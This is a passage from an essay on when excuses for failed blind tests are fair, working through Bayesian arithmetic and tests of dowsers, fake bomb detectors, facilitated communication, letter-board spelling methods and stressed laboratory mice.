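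Only one of the suggestions was right, but both were fair, because each gave astronomers something to look for that they would not otherwise have expected to find. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, writes that astronomers gave up on Vulcan mainly because nobody could explain why it should be invisible. Someone who kept believing in Vulcan anyway, and added that it was a planet nobody can see, would have been doing what Flew's explorer did.

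Boudry concludes that a move is ad hoc if it explains away a problem without yielding any independent prediction or other gain in explanation. He is more suspicious if the same move could explain away any result, or if people forget about it whenever the results are good. By this criterion, a complaint about a failed blind test is fair if it predicts some further result that would be unlikely if the ability did not exist, and if the person making it will drop it when that result doesn't appear.

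The motive for the complaint doesn't matter much. Le Verrier no doubt wanted to save Newton's theory. The complaint doesn't have to come before the test either, though it is more convincing if it does. The dog handlers complained about taped parcels only after the failures, but their complaint implied that dogs would do better with looser boxes, and they did. Consistency matters more, so someone who has boasted of succeeding in front of a doubter can't fairly blame a failure on the presence of doubters.

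An objection that can't be tested now may also become easy to test later. Grünbaum noticed this about scientific hypotheses in general, and Popper granted that some untestable ideas had later grown into science. So it would be wrong to call an objection false just because nobody has found a way to test it. But until someone does, the objection means only that the person who failed the blind test might have the ability, which is not evidence that they do.

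### What a failure is worth

If a complaint is fair but nobody has checked it yet, the failed test should count for less the more likely it is that blind conditions would suppress the ability.

Suppose someone thinks an ability is equally likely to be real or absent. Suppose also that a person with a real ability passes the test 95% of the time if nothing interferes, and that a person who is only guessing passes 5% of the time. Let *s* be the chance that blind conditions reduce a real ability to guessing.

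Someone with a real ability can fail in two ways. Either the conditions suppress it and the person guesses badly, which has a chance of 0.95 × *s*, or the conditions do no harm and the person has an off day, which has a chance of 0.05 × (1 − *s*). Together these come to 0.05 + 0.9*s*. Someone with no ability fails 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ability is real after one failure is therefore:

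(0.05 + 0.9*s*) ÷ (1 + 0.9*s*)

The table gives the probability that the ability is real after various results. "Lasting" means that if blind conditions affect a person once, they will affect that person every time. "Fresh" means that a person has a new chance of escaping the effect in each test.

| Chance of suppression (*s*) | After one failure | After ten failures, lasting | After ten failures, fresh | After one pass |
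|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 9% | below 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 33% | 0.2% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 47% | 27% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If suppression is rare, one failure is strong evidence that there is no ability. If suppression is certain (*s* = 1), a failure is no evidence against the ability, as defenders say. But the last column shows that a pass is then no evidence for it either, because if blind conditions always reduce the ability to guessing, anyone who passes must have done so by lucky guessing. Anyone who would treat a pass as evidence of the ability therefore doesn't believe that *s* is 1, and has to accept a failure as some evidence against it.

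The columns for ten failures show why more testing sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. A noisy room or a bad night's sleep affects each test separately. With *s* at 0.5, a real ability should escape suppression in about half of the tests, so ten failures in a row leave almost no chance that the ability is real. But some people might freeze in every test. The first failure makes it unlikely that the person has an ability they can use in the test. Either they always freeze or they have no ability, and they would fail further tests at the same rate in both cases. The probability that the ability is real therefore drops from 34% to 33% and stays there, however often the test is repeated. In general it can't fall below *s* ÷ (1 + *s*).

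A sceptic who keeps running the same test on such a person, or a defender who keeps giving the same excuse, is therefore wasting everyone's time.

The result also depends on how confident someone was before the test. With *s* at 0.5, someone who was 90% sure of the ability would still be 83% sure after one failure. This may partly explain why a test that seems decisive to a stranger doesn't persuade families. Their confidence may be reasonable if it comes from things a helper couldn't have supplied, but years of open conversations would have produced the same confidence if a helper had been giving the answers unwittingly.

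Nobody should choose *s* after seeing the failure. It is better to estimate it by giving the test to people who undoubtedly have the ability and seeing how many fail. For a message-passing test, these might be people with a similar diagnosis who type without a helper. If most of them fail, the test is at fault.

### Open trials and the pattern of errors

Another way to resolve the deadlock is to add open trials in the same room with the same people, since general stress should lower those scores too. If the speller takes one open trial and one blind trial in a session and passes only the open one, general stress probably doesn't explain the failure.

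If the ability is real but general stress suppresses it, the speller must have passed the open trial by a lucky guess and then failed the blind one as expected. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%. If the ability is real and nothing suppresses it, the speller passed the open trial as expected but had an off day in the blind one, which is equally unlikely. If there is no ability, and the helper's cues produce a pass in 95% of open trials, the chance of passing the open trial and failing the blind one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

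If the odds start even, the probability that the ability is real falls to 5%. The value of *s* doesn't affect this, because general stress now has to explain a success as well as a failure. Repetition also helps again, since a second pair of trials with the same result lowers the probability to about 0.3%.

These figures assume that stress is equally bad in both trials, which might be false if the helper knows she hasn't seen the picture and becomes tense. The remedy is to show her a different picture and let her think it is the same one.

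This arrangement also makes the wrong answers informative. A researcher might draw one picture for the speller and a different one for the helper from a set of ten. If stress makes the speller's answers random, about one in ten will match the helper's picture. If the helper is supplying nine answers in ten, about nine in ten will match it. Each match is nine times likelier if the answers come from the helper, so five matches in a row are 9⁵, or about 59,000, times likelier. Someone who had thought random errors a thousand times more plausible than the helper's influence would then favour the helper's influence by about 59 to one.

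Stressed people's answers aren't truly random, since they may repeat themselves or fall back on a favourite word. But if the researcher picks the helper's pictures at random, these habits would not make the speller's answers track the pictures from one trial to the next.

Errors can also be evidence of the speller's ability. Someone who looks at a mug and spells "cup", or gets only the first three letters right, has failed a strict test, but the helper's knowledge can't explain the answer. Some dogs showed a similar sign of ability when they lingered at a target but their team gave no alert. A defender who believes that blind testing suppresses a real ability should ask researchers to look for near misses like these.

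The five matches show where those five answers came from, but not that the speller can't read or couldn't learn to communicate in some other way. A literate person might give in to a helper's cues under pressure. But a defender who says so has accepted that the helper can write the messages, which is what the critics wanted to know.

### Dowsers who agreed to be tested

Dowsing offers some simple examples of people who felt sure of an ability, failed a blind test and then explained why. Dowsers look for water, metal and much else with a forked stick, a pair of bent wires or a pendulum, which seems to move by itself when they reach the right place. According to the James Randi Educational Foundation's *The Matter of Dowsing*, a document for people who wanted to try for its million-dollar prize, dowsers move it themselves without realising. The dowser being tested is therefore also the person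 who could give the answer away, so a trial is open if he knows where the target is.

Dowsers are unusually good test subjects. Randi thought them the most honest applicants for his prize, and caught only two trying to cheat. Most said they were right every time, and very few claimed a success rate below 90%, so even a short test should have revealed the ability they described.

Dowsers have long offered explanations for their failures. In 1556 the mining expert Georgius Agricola reported that supporters blamed "some peculiarity of the individual" for hindering the power of the metal. *Dowsing*, a chapter on the theory of the practice, adds that Agricola compared this to the belief that garlic juice stops a magnet from attracting iron. The garlic belief is false, but anyone with a magnet and some garlic can test it, while an unspecified peculiarity is harder to test.

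ECSO, a federation of European sceptics' groups, describes several tests. In one, a dowser said that he couldn't work indoors because of "energetic disturbances". The testers offered to hold the test outside if he could find some ground with a single "water vein" and nothing else to disturb him. He soon found a place on the lawn, and they marked the vein with sticks. Then they blindfolded him, walked him around until he had lost his bearings, and led him over the ground from different directions and distances. His path crossed the vein in some trials, and in the others the rod should have stayed still. He got none of the 15 trials right.

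His complaint about the building was fair by Boudry's standard because it implied that he would succeed on ground he had declared clean. The complaint turned out to be wrong. The testers let him try on a lawn he had chosen himself, so he couldn't easily blame the location when he failed.

A score of zero needn't mean anything strange, though it may look worse than chance. A rod that dips somewhere on every walk will be wrong on all the walks that miss the vein, and will usually dip in the wrong place on the others. The blindfold is a more serious weakness, because it took away the man's sight and balance as well as his knowledge of when he was near the vein. Pfungst avoided this problem by keeping Hans in blinders throughout. The testers could likewise have led the dowser across the lawn blindfolded but told him when he was approaching the vein. If his rod had then dipped in the right place,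 the blindfold could not have been the reason for his failure.

Hiding the target is simpler than covering the dowser's eyes. Another man tested by the same group had to say which of 50 cables were plugged in. He got 26 right, when guessing would give about 25. The pass mark of 40 was high enough to fail someone with a modest real ability, but a score of 26 is no evidence of one. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, describes a test in which a dowser looked for zinc ore under one of seven boxes. In the open run, his rod bent and sprang wildly. In the blind run, he found the ore on his third attempt, while picking at random would take four on average.

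The largest of these tests took place on a golf course at Mitta Mitta in Australia. Woods (2001) reported in *Divine result pleases Australian Skeptics* that 52 diviners tried to tell which of 20 bottles held water and which held sand. The organisers had wrapped the bottles in brown paper, and the diviners could calibrate their equipment first and take as long as they liked. The best score was 14, from a woman who had never divined before. If 52 people chose by tossing coins, about three would score 14 or more on average.

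Halfway through the test, some angry diviners said that underground streams were interfering and demanded that the organisers move the bottles. The organisers asked them to draw the streams on a map. Seven people did, and according to the chief inspector of Australian Skeptics, their maps had nothing in common. This was a good check on the complaint, because people who can sense streams well enough to be disturbed by them ought to agree on where they are. One diviner still thought that the test should have taken place somewhere with no underground water. That objection might have been reasonable if the diviners had been able to agree on such a place.

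Looking for bottles on a golf course is also very different from finding a site for a farmer's well, and some dowsers say they can find only natural water. A 1949 test in Maine came closer to their usual work. The American Society for Psychical Research, which was not a hostile organiser, took 27 dowsers to a field with no surface clues to water. The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes an account in which the dowsers "failed completely" to estimate the water's depth or amount, while a geologist and an engineer successfully predicted its depth at 16 sites. Since those two could predict depth, the field did not make that task impossible.

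Some studies have produced disputed results. In the late 1980s, researchers in Munich screened nearly 500 dowsers and kept the best 43 for tests in a barn. On the ground floor, a wagon carried a pipe with running water to a random point along a ten-metre line, which the dowser had to locate from the floor above. McGill University describes good precautions: a computer chose the positions, a magician checked the barn for ways to cheat, and the researcher beside the dowser didn't know where the wagon was. The team concluded that a few of the 43 had real skill, though most showed none. Center for Inquiry (1999) published a reply in which the physiologist Jim Enright plotted all 843 results and argued that they looked like chance.

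The Munich researchers' claim that dowsing is real but rare is fair, and a new set of trials could test it. If a few people are gifted, the same few should do well again, but if they were only lucky, other people will do well instead. Picking out the best performers afterwards can't distinguish skill from luck, because any group of 43 guessers contains a few who do better than the rest.

### Detectors that don't detect

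Dowsing has done more harm since companies began selling it to soldiers and police as technology. The Mexican armed forces widely used the GT200, a hand-held device that supposedly detected drugs and explosives from a distance. In *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013) describe a double-blind test in which certified operators had to find more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets hidden in one of eight boxes spread around a large ballroom. They succeeded in three of 20 attempts. Guessing would produce two or three successes on average, and a device that was right half the time would do that badly in only about one in 800 such tests.

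IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) lists the operators' explanations for the failure and the testers' answers. The operators said marijuana vapour might have contaminated the room, although they had brought a cannabis card themselves to improve the device's performance. They said they needed a trained dog, but the test was of the device. They also said the device couldn't point to an exact spot, but the manual gave its error as only two metres.

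They also said that climbing the stairs to the ballroom had left them agitated. The testers had let them rest as long as they wanted, which is a good answer. The complaint is also odd because the army was supposed to be using a machine, whereas agitation might well affect a dowser, who is part of his own instrument. A bomb detector that stops working after a soldier climbs some stairs would be dangerous to rely on, even if it worked perfectly at other times.

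The test broke double-blind rules because the operators took turns and so learned how they were doing before it ended. This gave them another reason to object to the test and might have discouraged them, but it could hardly have stopped a working detector from finding the pills.

Testers can sometimes check an excuse directly. In 2002 Sandia National Laboratories ran a double-blind test of a similar device, the MOLE, and found it no better than guessing. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Product Alert MOLE Programmable Detection System*, further tests found no contamination that could have interfered. Testers can also remove an excuse in advance. In a test of a "human presence detector", Sandia hid a person in one of five crates and let a senior manager from the manufacturer operate the device, so the company could not blame an inexperienced operator when it failed.

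Many other excuses would be easy to check. Randi heard dowsers blame humidity, indigestion, the planets and the observers' attitude. A dowser with indigestion could be tested again when he felt better. But some excuses fit any result. Randi also heard complaints about too much noise and too much silence, and a dowser could make one or the other in most rooms. The New England Skeptical Society's *Dowsing in Connecticut* mentions "remanence", a trace that water supposedly leaves behind. A dowser who points to dry ground can always say that it used to be wet. This would be a fair complaint if he named places where water had stood and a historian confirmed them with old maps, but it predicts nothing if he only uses it to explain a result afterward.

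Randi's foundation urged dowsers to try a double-blind test at home before they applied for the prize, and offered to help them design one. Testing at home would remove the strangers, the sceptics and most of the pressure. Randi expected the dowsers to refuse because they thought such a test unnecessary.

### If blindness itself destroys the ability

A defender may accept all this and stop blaming failures on stress, noise and unfriendly observers, but still argue, much as von Osten did, that blinding itself destroys the ability because the ability depends on the helper's knowledge. Ordinary open and blind trials can't distinguish this from cueing, since both would produce the same results. A defender who takes this position can therefore no longer cite good open results as evidence of an ability.

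Showing the helper a different picture from the speller's can still test the objection. If blind testing suppresses ability because a helper who doesn't know the answer feels uncertain, then a helper who is confident of the wrong answer should do no harm, and the speller should name the picture the speller saw. Jaswal and colleagues accept that some spellers have named the helper's picture instead. A defender could reply that the helper has to be right as well as confident. But then spellers would answer for themselves when the helper already has the right answer and give the helper's answer when she has the wrong one, which is hard to distinguish from the helper answering every time.

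The position also conflicts with what people use these abilities for. A farmer hires a dowser because nobody knows where the water is. If not knowing the answer were enough to stop the ability from working, the dowser would fail there too, and the stories of past successes would have to be wrong.

Some dowsers respond that their power works only when someone really needs water. This is a different objection, because it blames the artificial setting of the test rather than the blinding. Researchers could test it by comparing wells dug on dowsers' advice with wells that neighbours dug without it in the same kind of ground. Without that comparison, a successful well proves little, since in many places anyone who digs deep enough will find water.

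The position has more serious consequences for people who spell with a helper. They need to be able to say where it hurts, who frightened them or whether they want to go home, and often the helper cannot know. An ability that works only when the helper already knows the answer would be no use to them then. If the helper is confident but mistaken, her mistake will appear on the board as if it were the speller's own words.

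## Facilitated communication tested on terms its advocates asked for

Advocates of facilitated communication blame failed tests on strangers, unfamiliar rooms, doubt, lack of practice and the demand to name things on cue. A tester can change all of these and still hide the answer from the facilitator. Researchers have done this for more than thirty years, some because they believed in the method and wanted to prove it worked.

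Some of the earliest tests took place in Australia, where Rosemary Crossley had developed the method. Australian professionals and parents published formal statements of concern in 1988, and the government sponsored an inquiry in 1989. Gina Green, who later tested the method, writes in Skeptic that Crossley resisted objective testing, saying that people who used facilitation refused to cooperate when anyone questioned their competence. The inquiry ran some small tests anyway. When facilitators didn't know the answers, the people they helped communicated no better than others had already expected.

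One Australian exercise had a friendlier design. Someone gave each person a gift while the facilitator was away, and the facilitator then helped the person spell what it was. Three people succeeded, and advocates often cite this as proof. Green objects that the report contained almost no detail about the three people or the procedure, that each did only one trial, and that one reportedly typed without help. Those are good reasons not to rely on the result, but it deserved a follow-up with more gifts. The exercise also showed that a blind test needn't feel hostile, and that some users of the method were willing to take one.

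### A test its organisers expected to pass

In 1991 staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, became interested in facilitated communication. Three of them trained through Syracuse University, where Douglas Biklen was promoting the method, and then taught their colleagues. Douglas Wheeler and three co-authors set out to produce evidence that would convince sceptics. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a site critical of the method, quotes their 1993 paper as saying they began the study "with every expectation that it would provide at least some objective evidence".

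The study included the 12 people in the centre's autism programme who communicated best through facilitation. Nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the method. They told the participants that the purpose was to show others that it was real, and all 12 typed that they were willing to help. Parents, guardians or a committee also gave permission, since the typed consent might not have been the participants' own.

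The facilitators let participants get used to the room beforehand, chose pictures of everyday objects, kept the sessions short and took breaks when anyone seemed restless. A screen let the researchers show a picture to one partner without the other seeing it. In some trials, only the participant saw a picture and then typed its name with the facilitator's physical support. Other trials were the same, except that the facilitator could offer encouragement but no physical support. In the remaining trials, both partners saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and neither could tell whether the pictures matched.

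Staff unfamiliar with the method judged the answers and found no clearly correct answer to the participant's picture in 180 trials. That total presumably excludes the trials with matching pictures, because the pairs typed the right name when both partners had seen the same thing, according to *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014). When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for those the facilitators had seen, according to the abstract reproduced in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. Other answers were unintelligible or were real words unrelated to the participant's picture.

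Advocates have since replied that autistic people have trouble finding words under pressure. That might explain a blank answer, or "drink" for a picture of a cup, but it doesn't explain why the typed answers named pictures the participants had never seen.

The results devastated the facilitators, whose reactions appear in the 1993 documentary *Prisoners of Silence*. Wheeler and his co-authors concluded that the facilitators had been controlling the typing without knowing it. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator who now criticizes the method, went through double-blind testing too. In *Putting FC/S2C/RPM to the Test*, she writes that she understands why others are reluctant to be tested. She recommends supporting both partners before, during and after a test, and warns facilitators to prepare for either result.

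A facilitator may keep using the method after failing such a test. *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by the same critical site, describes a case in which a facilitated accusation of sexual abuse led officials to remove a child from home. A controlled test indicated that the facilitator was the source of the messages, and the child went back to the family. The facilitator remained convinced and kept using the method in her classroom.

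### Familiar rooms, games and more practice

An advocate could still say that a screen and a stack of pictures made the Schenectady test artificial. Other researchers changed the task, the setting or the amount of preparation while hiding the answer from the facilitator.

| Researchers | What they changed | Result when the facilitator did not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eberlin and others, 1993 | 20 hours of training between two tests | None of 21 people showed unexpected literacy |
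| Moore and others, 1993 | A conversation about a recent activity in place of naming a picture | None of five could describe it |
| Montee and others, 1995 | Natural setting, familiar partners, sessions stopped at signs of anxiety | No valid messages from seven people |
| Vazquez, 1995 | A game, repeated over five months | No independent messages from three people |

During Eberlin's training sessions, some facilitators reported newfound abilities that did not appear in the test. One of Vazquez's participants was shown a banana and typed "little green garbage truck". A 1996 study of 20 students was meant to progress from an easy task, choosing one picture out of five, to spelling a word. None of the students reached the spelling stage, according to *Abdication Patterns in FCed Individuals*.

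Green reviewed 25 evaluations involving 194 people, most of whom worked with their usual facilitators. Sixteen found no valid messages. In the other nine, 23 people sometimes gave a correct answer that the facilitator didn't know. These answers were mostly single words, and most were no more advanced than what those people could already say, sign or read without facilitation. So a few people probably did communicate some words of their own, but none showed the hidden eloquence that had made the method famous. Green also questions whether anxiety explains the failures, since people said to be too anxious to name a picture appear on television and before large conference audiences.

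Saloviita and colleagues made perhaps the most careful attempt to meet the advocates' conditions. They tested every child who used facilitation at two schools in a Finnish city of about 200,000, the only schools there known to use it regularly, so they could not be accused of picking the wrong children. The 11 children were aged 7 to 15 and had used the method for one to three years, usually to type full sentences. School staff had come to believe that six of them were of normal or superior intelligence.

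The tester was the school speech therapist, who already knew all the children and their facilitators. She worked mostly in her usual therapy room, for 20 to 30 minutes at a time, and stopped if a child or facilitator seemed tense. When she showed the child something, she held it out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. She didn't use a screen, in case it seemed strange. She accepted misspellings and words with a similar meaning.

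| Task | What the facilitator saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | The object | 93%, and 83% in a later round |
| Naming an object | Nothing | 2% |
| Naming a picture | Different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | One word loosely connected with it | 0 of 35 |
| Reading and spelling a word | The same word | 18 of 28 |
| Reading and spelling a word | A different word | 2 of 72 |

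Overall, the children gave 81 correct answers out of 100 when the facilitator knew the answer, and 3 out of 190 in the blind trials. The later round of object naming reused objects from the blind round, so the children hadn't failed because the objects were too hard. The blind round also hadn't upset them so much that they could no longer type.

The picture task accepted rough descriptions, which was meant to help anyone who had trouble finding an exact word. For a picture of a sleeping rabbit, the facilitators were given only the word "sleeps", and nobody typed anything about a rabbit. One boy, whom a psychologist credited with superior intelligence and a photographic memory, typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". In the reading task, when the two partners had seen different words, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers.

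The therapist also asked eight children to spell their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. None of them could, although one boy could write his name with a pen. Because the facilitators knew the answers this time, it is hard to argue, as von Osten did about his horse, that the helper's ignorance had destroyed the child's confidence. A facilitator with closed eyes might hold a child's hand in the wrong place, but a child who was choosing the letters could have moved it. When the therapist quietly turned the keyboard face down, two children turned it back over and the others went on tapping the blank side.

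Two of the children could read and write short words by themselves, and facilitation made them do worse. One girl, typing alone with all ten fingers, correctly described a picture of a teddy bear eating honey. With a facilitator who hadn't seen the picture, she produced nonsense. The test and surroundings were the same both times, so the test can't have suppressed her ability to spell.

The study had weaknesses. Facilitators could have peeked, though that would have raised the blind scores. The researchers knew which trials were blind when they marked the answers, but a second marker who didn't know re-marked about a quarter of them and agreed on 99%. Some children resisted being facilitated, at times by force, and the therapist then stopped. Staff said this also happened in ordinary lessons, which would weaken an advocate's argument that the children were distressed at being tested.

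The researchers excused one child after a single task because her mother placed great importance on the facilitated messages, and school staff feared how more bad results would affect her. After the study, one school stopped using facilitation and the other continued.

### Studies that advocates count as successes

The best known of the blind tests that advocates cite is a 1996 study by Donald Cardinal, Darlene Hanson and John Wakeham of 43 students who used facilitation in familiar classrooms with familiar partners. While the facilitator was out of the room, a recorder showed the student a word chosen at random from a list of 100, said it aloud and explained it. The facilitator then came in and supported the student's arm or hand while the student tried to spell the word. The students made about 3,800 attempts over six weeks. Cardinal and his colleagues concluded that some students could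 pass on accurate information and that practice helped, which might explain why people had failed shorter tests.

The psychologist James Todd writes in an article on Science 2.0 that 372 answers, just under 10%, were correct. He adds that the students produced more than 400 correctly spelled words that were wrong, and that the facilitators had seen the list of words in advance. He takes this as evidence that the facilitators were guessing.

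Guessing from the list can't be the whole explanation. Someone who picked blindly from 100 words would be right about 38 times in 3,800 attempts, and the students were right nearly ten times as often. But if a student managed only the first letter, a facilitator who knew the list would have just a few words left to choose from. The recorder could also have given the answer away unintentionally, by looking up at the wrong letter or starting to write before hearing the right one. Boynton points out in *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham’s 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a series of posts, that the recorder knew the word and stayed to write down the letters as the facilitator called them out.

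It isn't clear that facilitation helped these students. They qualified for the study only if they got no more than one word in five right when nobody touched them. Their average of one word in ten with support may be no better than they could do without it. In 2025, Boynton asked Cardinal for the missing figures. He told her that the published version had left out a lot of data, which he could no longer supply.

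He also said that he meant the study to test whether practice with facilitation would help students spell independently, not to settle who was writing. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the paper's title was "Investigation of authorship in facilitated communication", as Boynton notes, and advocates cite it as proof of authorship. Showing the student and facilitator different words would have been the best way to find out whose answer it was, but the team had decided against it because they didn't want students to compete with facilitators for the answer.

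According to Boynton's analysis, nobody could make out the intended word in 71% of the wrong answers, while 14% were recognisable misspellings of it. She attributes even the misspellings to unconscious movements by the facilitator. But a facilitator who doesn't know the word has no reason to come close to it, so these misspellings count somewhat in the students' favour, unless the recorder was giving hints. Repeating the study with the recorder out of the room and a list the facilitators had never seen would help settle the matter.

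In another 1996 study, Sheehan and Matuozzi used a format closer to conversation. One facilitator showed each of three people a video or picture, or read them a passage, and discussed it with them. A second facilitator, who hadn't been present, then helped them answer questions about it. According to Boynton's *Narrowing Responses to Questions by Using Facilitator Prompts?*, the most successful participant, Lester, passed on information in 49 of 289 exchanges, or 17%. The other two did so in 8.6% and 2.2%.

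The facilitator who knew the answers stayed in the room during the questioning. She could ask questions, offer multiple-choice answers and cover parts of the letter board when someone kept making the same mistake. There were also too few facilitators, so they swapped roles, and the one who wasn't supposed to know the answers had often already seen the materials with someone else. Sheehan and Matuozzi knew that critics worried about cues but didn't think subtle ones could have made the difference. They had some reason to allow plenty of encouragement, since people who struggle to communicate may need it, but the second facilitator could have provided it alone. Lester sometimes answered by speaking, or by typing or pointing without help, so he may well have been communicating, but we can infer little from that about the other two, who answered only through facilitation.

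Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, came closer to what advocates call a fair test. Nine people played computer games with their regular facilitators over seven to ten hour-long sessions. In the main game, the player matched a word to one of four definitions by choosing a letter from A to D. Players decided when to start and stop. Before each blind run, Olney asked their permission, then turned the monitor so the facilitator couldn't see it.

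Four of the nine players did significantly better than the 25% expected by chance in at least one blind run, with best scores between 41% and 70%. Across all blind runs of ten or more questions, the players got about 44% right, far more than luck would explain. This is the best result for the advocates' side.

Either some of these people could read, or information was reaching them from someone other than the facilitator. Olney sat beside the player and could see the screen. She thought it unlikely that she had given cues but admitted it was possible. When the four successful players each tried ten questions without physical support, they got nine of the 40 right, about what guessing would produce. One man, Gary, accounted for five of the nine. An advocate could say that the others needed support to control their hands, while a critic could say that Olney's reactions had influenced the typing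 through that support. Olney didn't think the evidence was enough to claim unequivocally that they could read. She could have found out more by repeating the game while she was in another room.

Families could also check the everyday messages that seem to contain something the facilitator didn't know. A grandparent could write down a destination, take the person there, and tell nobody else where they went until the person had spelled it.

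### The letter-board methods

The newer letter-board methods have had much less testing. The Transmitter reports that a journal was about to publish a message-passing study in 2018. The researchers had hoped to recruit several people, but the paper became a case study of one minimally verbal son and his mother, who was his facilitator. She had told others she was taking part, so they could have identified her, and she withdrew her consent. The journal never published the paper. According to its abstract, which is still on a preprint server, the researchers ran both open and blind tests and found no evidence of authentic communication. A result from one pair would have been limited but useful evidence.

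Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, looked for controlled trials of the best-known letter-board method and found none that met their criteria. Ralf Schlosser and a similar team later widened the search to include spelling to communicate and other variants, in the 2026 review that Jaswal criticised. None of the 5,856 publications they found met their standard.

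This second review has drawn harsh criticism. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism points out that Schlosser's team wrote in their plan that they expected to find few or no studies. They excluded 5,830 publications after reading only the abstracts, and examined 25 in full. Eligible studies had to control what the facilitator and the speller each knew. This ruled out work that relied only on eye movements, finger movements or the style of the text, including Jaswal's own eye-tracking study. Jaswal calls these methods standard in his field. He also complains that the review's introduction relies on the reviewers' own commentaries, policy statements and blog posts.

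The complaint about self-citation seems fair, but it doesn't affect what the search found. The criterion is also less narrow than Jaswal suggests, because it doesn't require anyone to name pictures for a stranger. The Australian gifts or Olney's computer game could have satisfied it if researchers had used them with a letter board.

But an empty review shows only that nobody has published a study that would reveal whether the methods work. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* nevertheless recommends against using them until such studies have shown them to be valid. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* argues that this kind of recommendation is justified because a closely related method has failed its tests and attributing words to the wrong person can do serious harm. In June 2026 the National Autism Center and May Institute also concluded that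 the methods lack established evidence of independent communication, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

The resemblance to the older method justifies caution but can't replace a test. Touch gives a facilitator an easy way to steer, so removing it might have solved part of the problem. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism asks why critics who see a gap in the research don't fill it themselves. Boynton answers that they can't without people to test, and that proponents refuse to take part.

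### Who wrote the words, and what the person understands

Later reviews of the older method have mostly agreed with the early ones. Mostert's *Facilitated communication since 1995* (2001) supported the conclusions of previous reviews, and Hemsley and Bryant (2018), in *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence*, found no studies showing that the disabled person was the author. *Facilitated communication and authorship* goes further and concludes that facilitators write the messages, not the people they support. That fits most of the pairs researchers have tested, but it is too sweeping for the few people who sometimes gave answers their facilitators didn't know. It can only be an inference about untested pairs.

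None of these tests measured how much the disabled person understood. If a facilitator types "hat" when the person has seen a cup, the facilitator wrote the word, but the person may know what a cup is. In the Finnish study, eight of ten children pointed without help to all ten pictures that the therapist named, but only two could do the same with letters and numbers. Most of them evidently understood some spoken words, even though they couldn't have spelled the sentences that appeared under their names.

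Thinking Person's Guide to Autism cites a study, co-authored by Helen Tager-Flusberg, which suggests that about a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can express. Advocates are right to worry about such people. But a facilitator who unknowingly writes their messages makes it harder to discover what they know, because the people around them think they are already communicating.

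A better method can sometimes reveal an ability that facilitation can't. In 1994 Simon, Toll and Whitehair asked seven students to describe school activities to facilitators who didn't know what had happened, or had been told the wrong thing. Two of the students seemed to pass on some information. The researchers later tested one of them again, using both facilitation and a system of communicating by handing over pictures. Neither the facilitator nor the teacher who received the pictures knew the right answer. The student didn't get a single message across with facilitation, but was right every time with the pictures and preferred using them.

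## Cases in which a test did hide a real ability

The student who could convey messages with pictures but not with facilitation had an ability that one method did not reveal. Scientists have found other cases in which a flaw in the test caused a capable subject to fail. They named what they thought was interfering, then removed it or worked around it without letting anyone else supply the answer.

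### Mice too frightened to sniff

Laboratory workers usually pick up mice by the tail. Mice dislike this and are slow to get used to it. Gouveia and Hurst (2017), in *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing*, investigated whether the resulting fear was spoiling behavioural tests.

Researchers randomly assigned 48 female mice to three kinds of handling. Handlers lifted some by the base of the tail, carried others in a plastic tunnel from the home cage, and cupped the rest in their hands. They handled each mouse for about two seconds at each of five cage cleanings. Each mouse then took a test that mice normally find easy. A researcher put it in an otherwise empty arena with a smear of urine from a male mouse for three five-minute trials, then replaced the smear with urine from a different male. A mouse that can tell the two apart should gradually lose interest in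 the first smell and then sniff more at the new one.

As a group, the 15 tunnel-handled mice that completed the test did both, and each sniffed longer at the new smell than it had in the previous trial. The 16 tail-handled mice did neither, and in each of the four trials most of them didn't sniff the urine. The cupped mice reacted to the new smell more strongly than the tail-handled mice, but less consistently than the tunnel-handled mice.

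In a direct comparison of the groups, handling clearly affected how mice reacted to the new smell (p = .003), but not how quickly they lost interest in the old one (p = .67), because interest in the first trial was low in every group. In a second experiment, with 32 mice, handling affected both.

Gouveia and Hurst also had evidence about the cause. Before the test, a handler held a gloved hand in the open cage for a minute. Tail-handled mice spent 6% of that time investigating it and cupped mice 28%. Tunnel-handled mice, which were also offered their tunnel, spent 40%. In the arena, the tail-handled mice moved around less, and they more often stretched forward cautiously and drew back. After the researchers adjusted for how much each mouse explored, handling method made no further difference to its score. The tail-handled mice could presumably smell the urine as well as the others, but were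 too anxious to go near it.

Putting the urine near a wall, where a nervous mouse prefers to stay, didn't help the tail-handled mice. Ten minutes in the empty arena beforehand helped them somewhat, but they still reacted much more weakly than the tunnel-handled mice, which did well with or without that time.

The researchers necessarily knew how they had picked up each mouse, so they might have measured the sniffing too generously in some groups. That could hardly explain why most of one group never approached the smell. Also, no one had an obvious way to tell a mouse alone in an arena to sniff longer because the urine was new. The claim that stress had suppressed a real ability was correct for these mice, though they were from an anxious strain and calmer mice might suffer less.

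### A boy with nothing to say

In the 1960s, some American educational psychologists believed that black children in poor city districts did badly at school because they had hardly learned to talk. One of them, Carl Bereiter, planned a preschool programme that treated four-year-olds "as if the children had no language at all". The linguist William Labov, whose work advocates of letter boards now cite, studied the speech of young people in Harlem from 1965 to 1968 and thought the psychologists' interviews were at fault.

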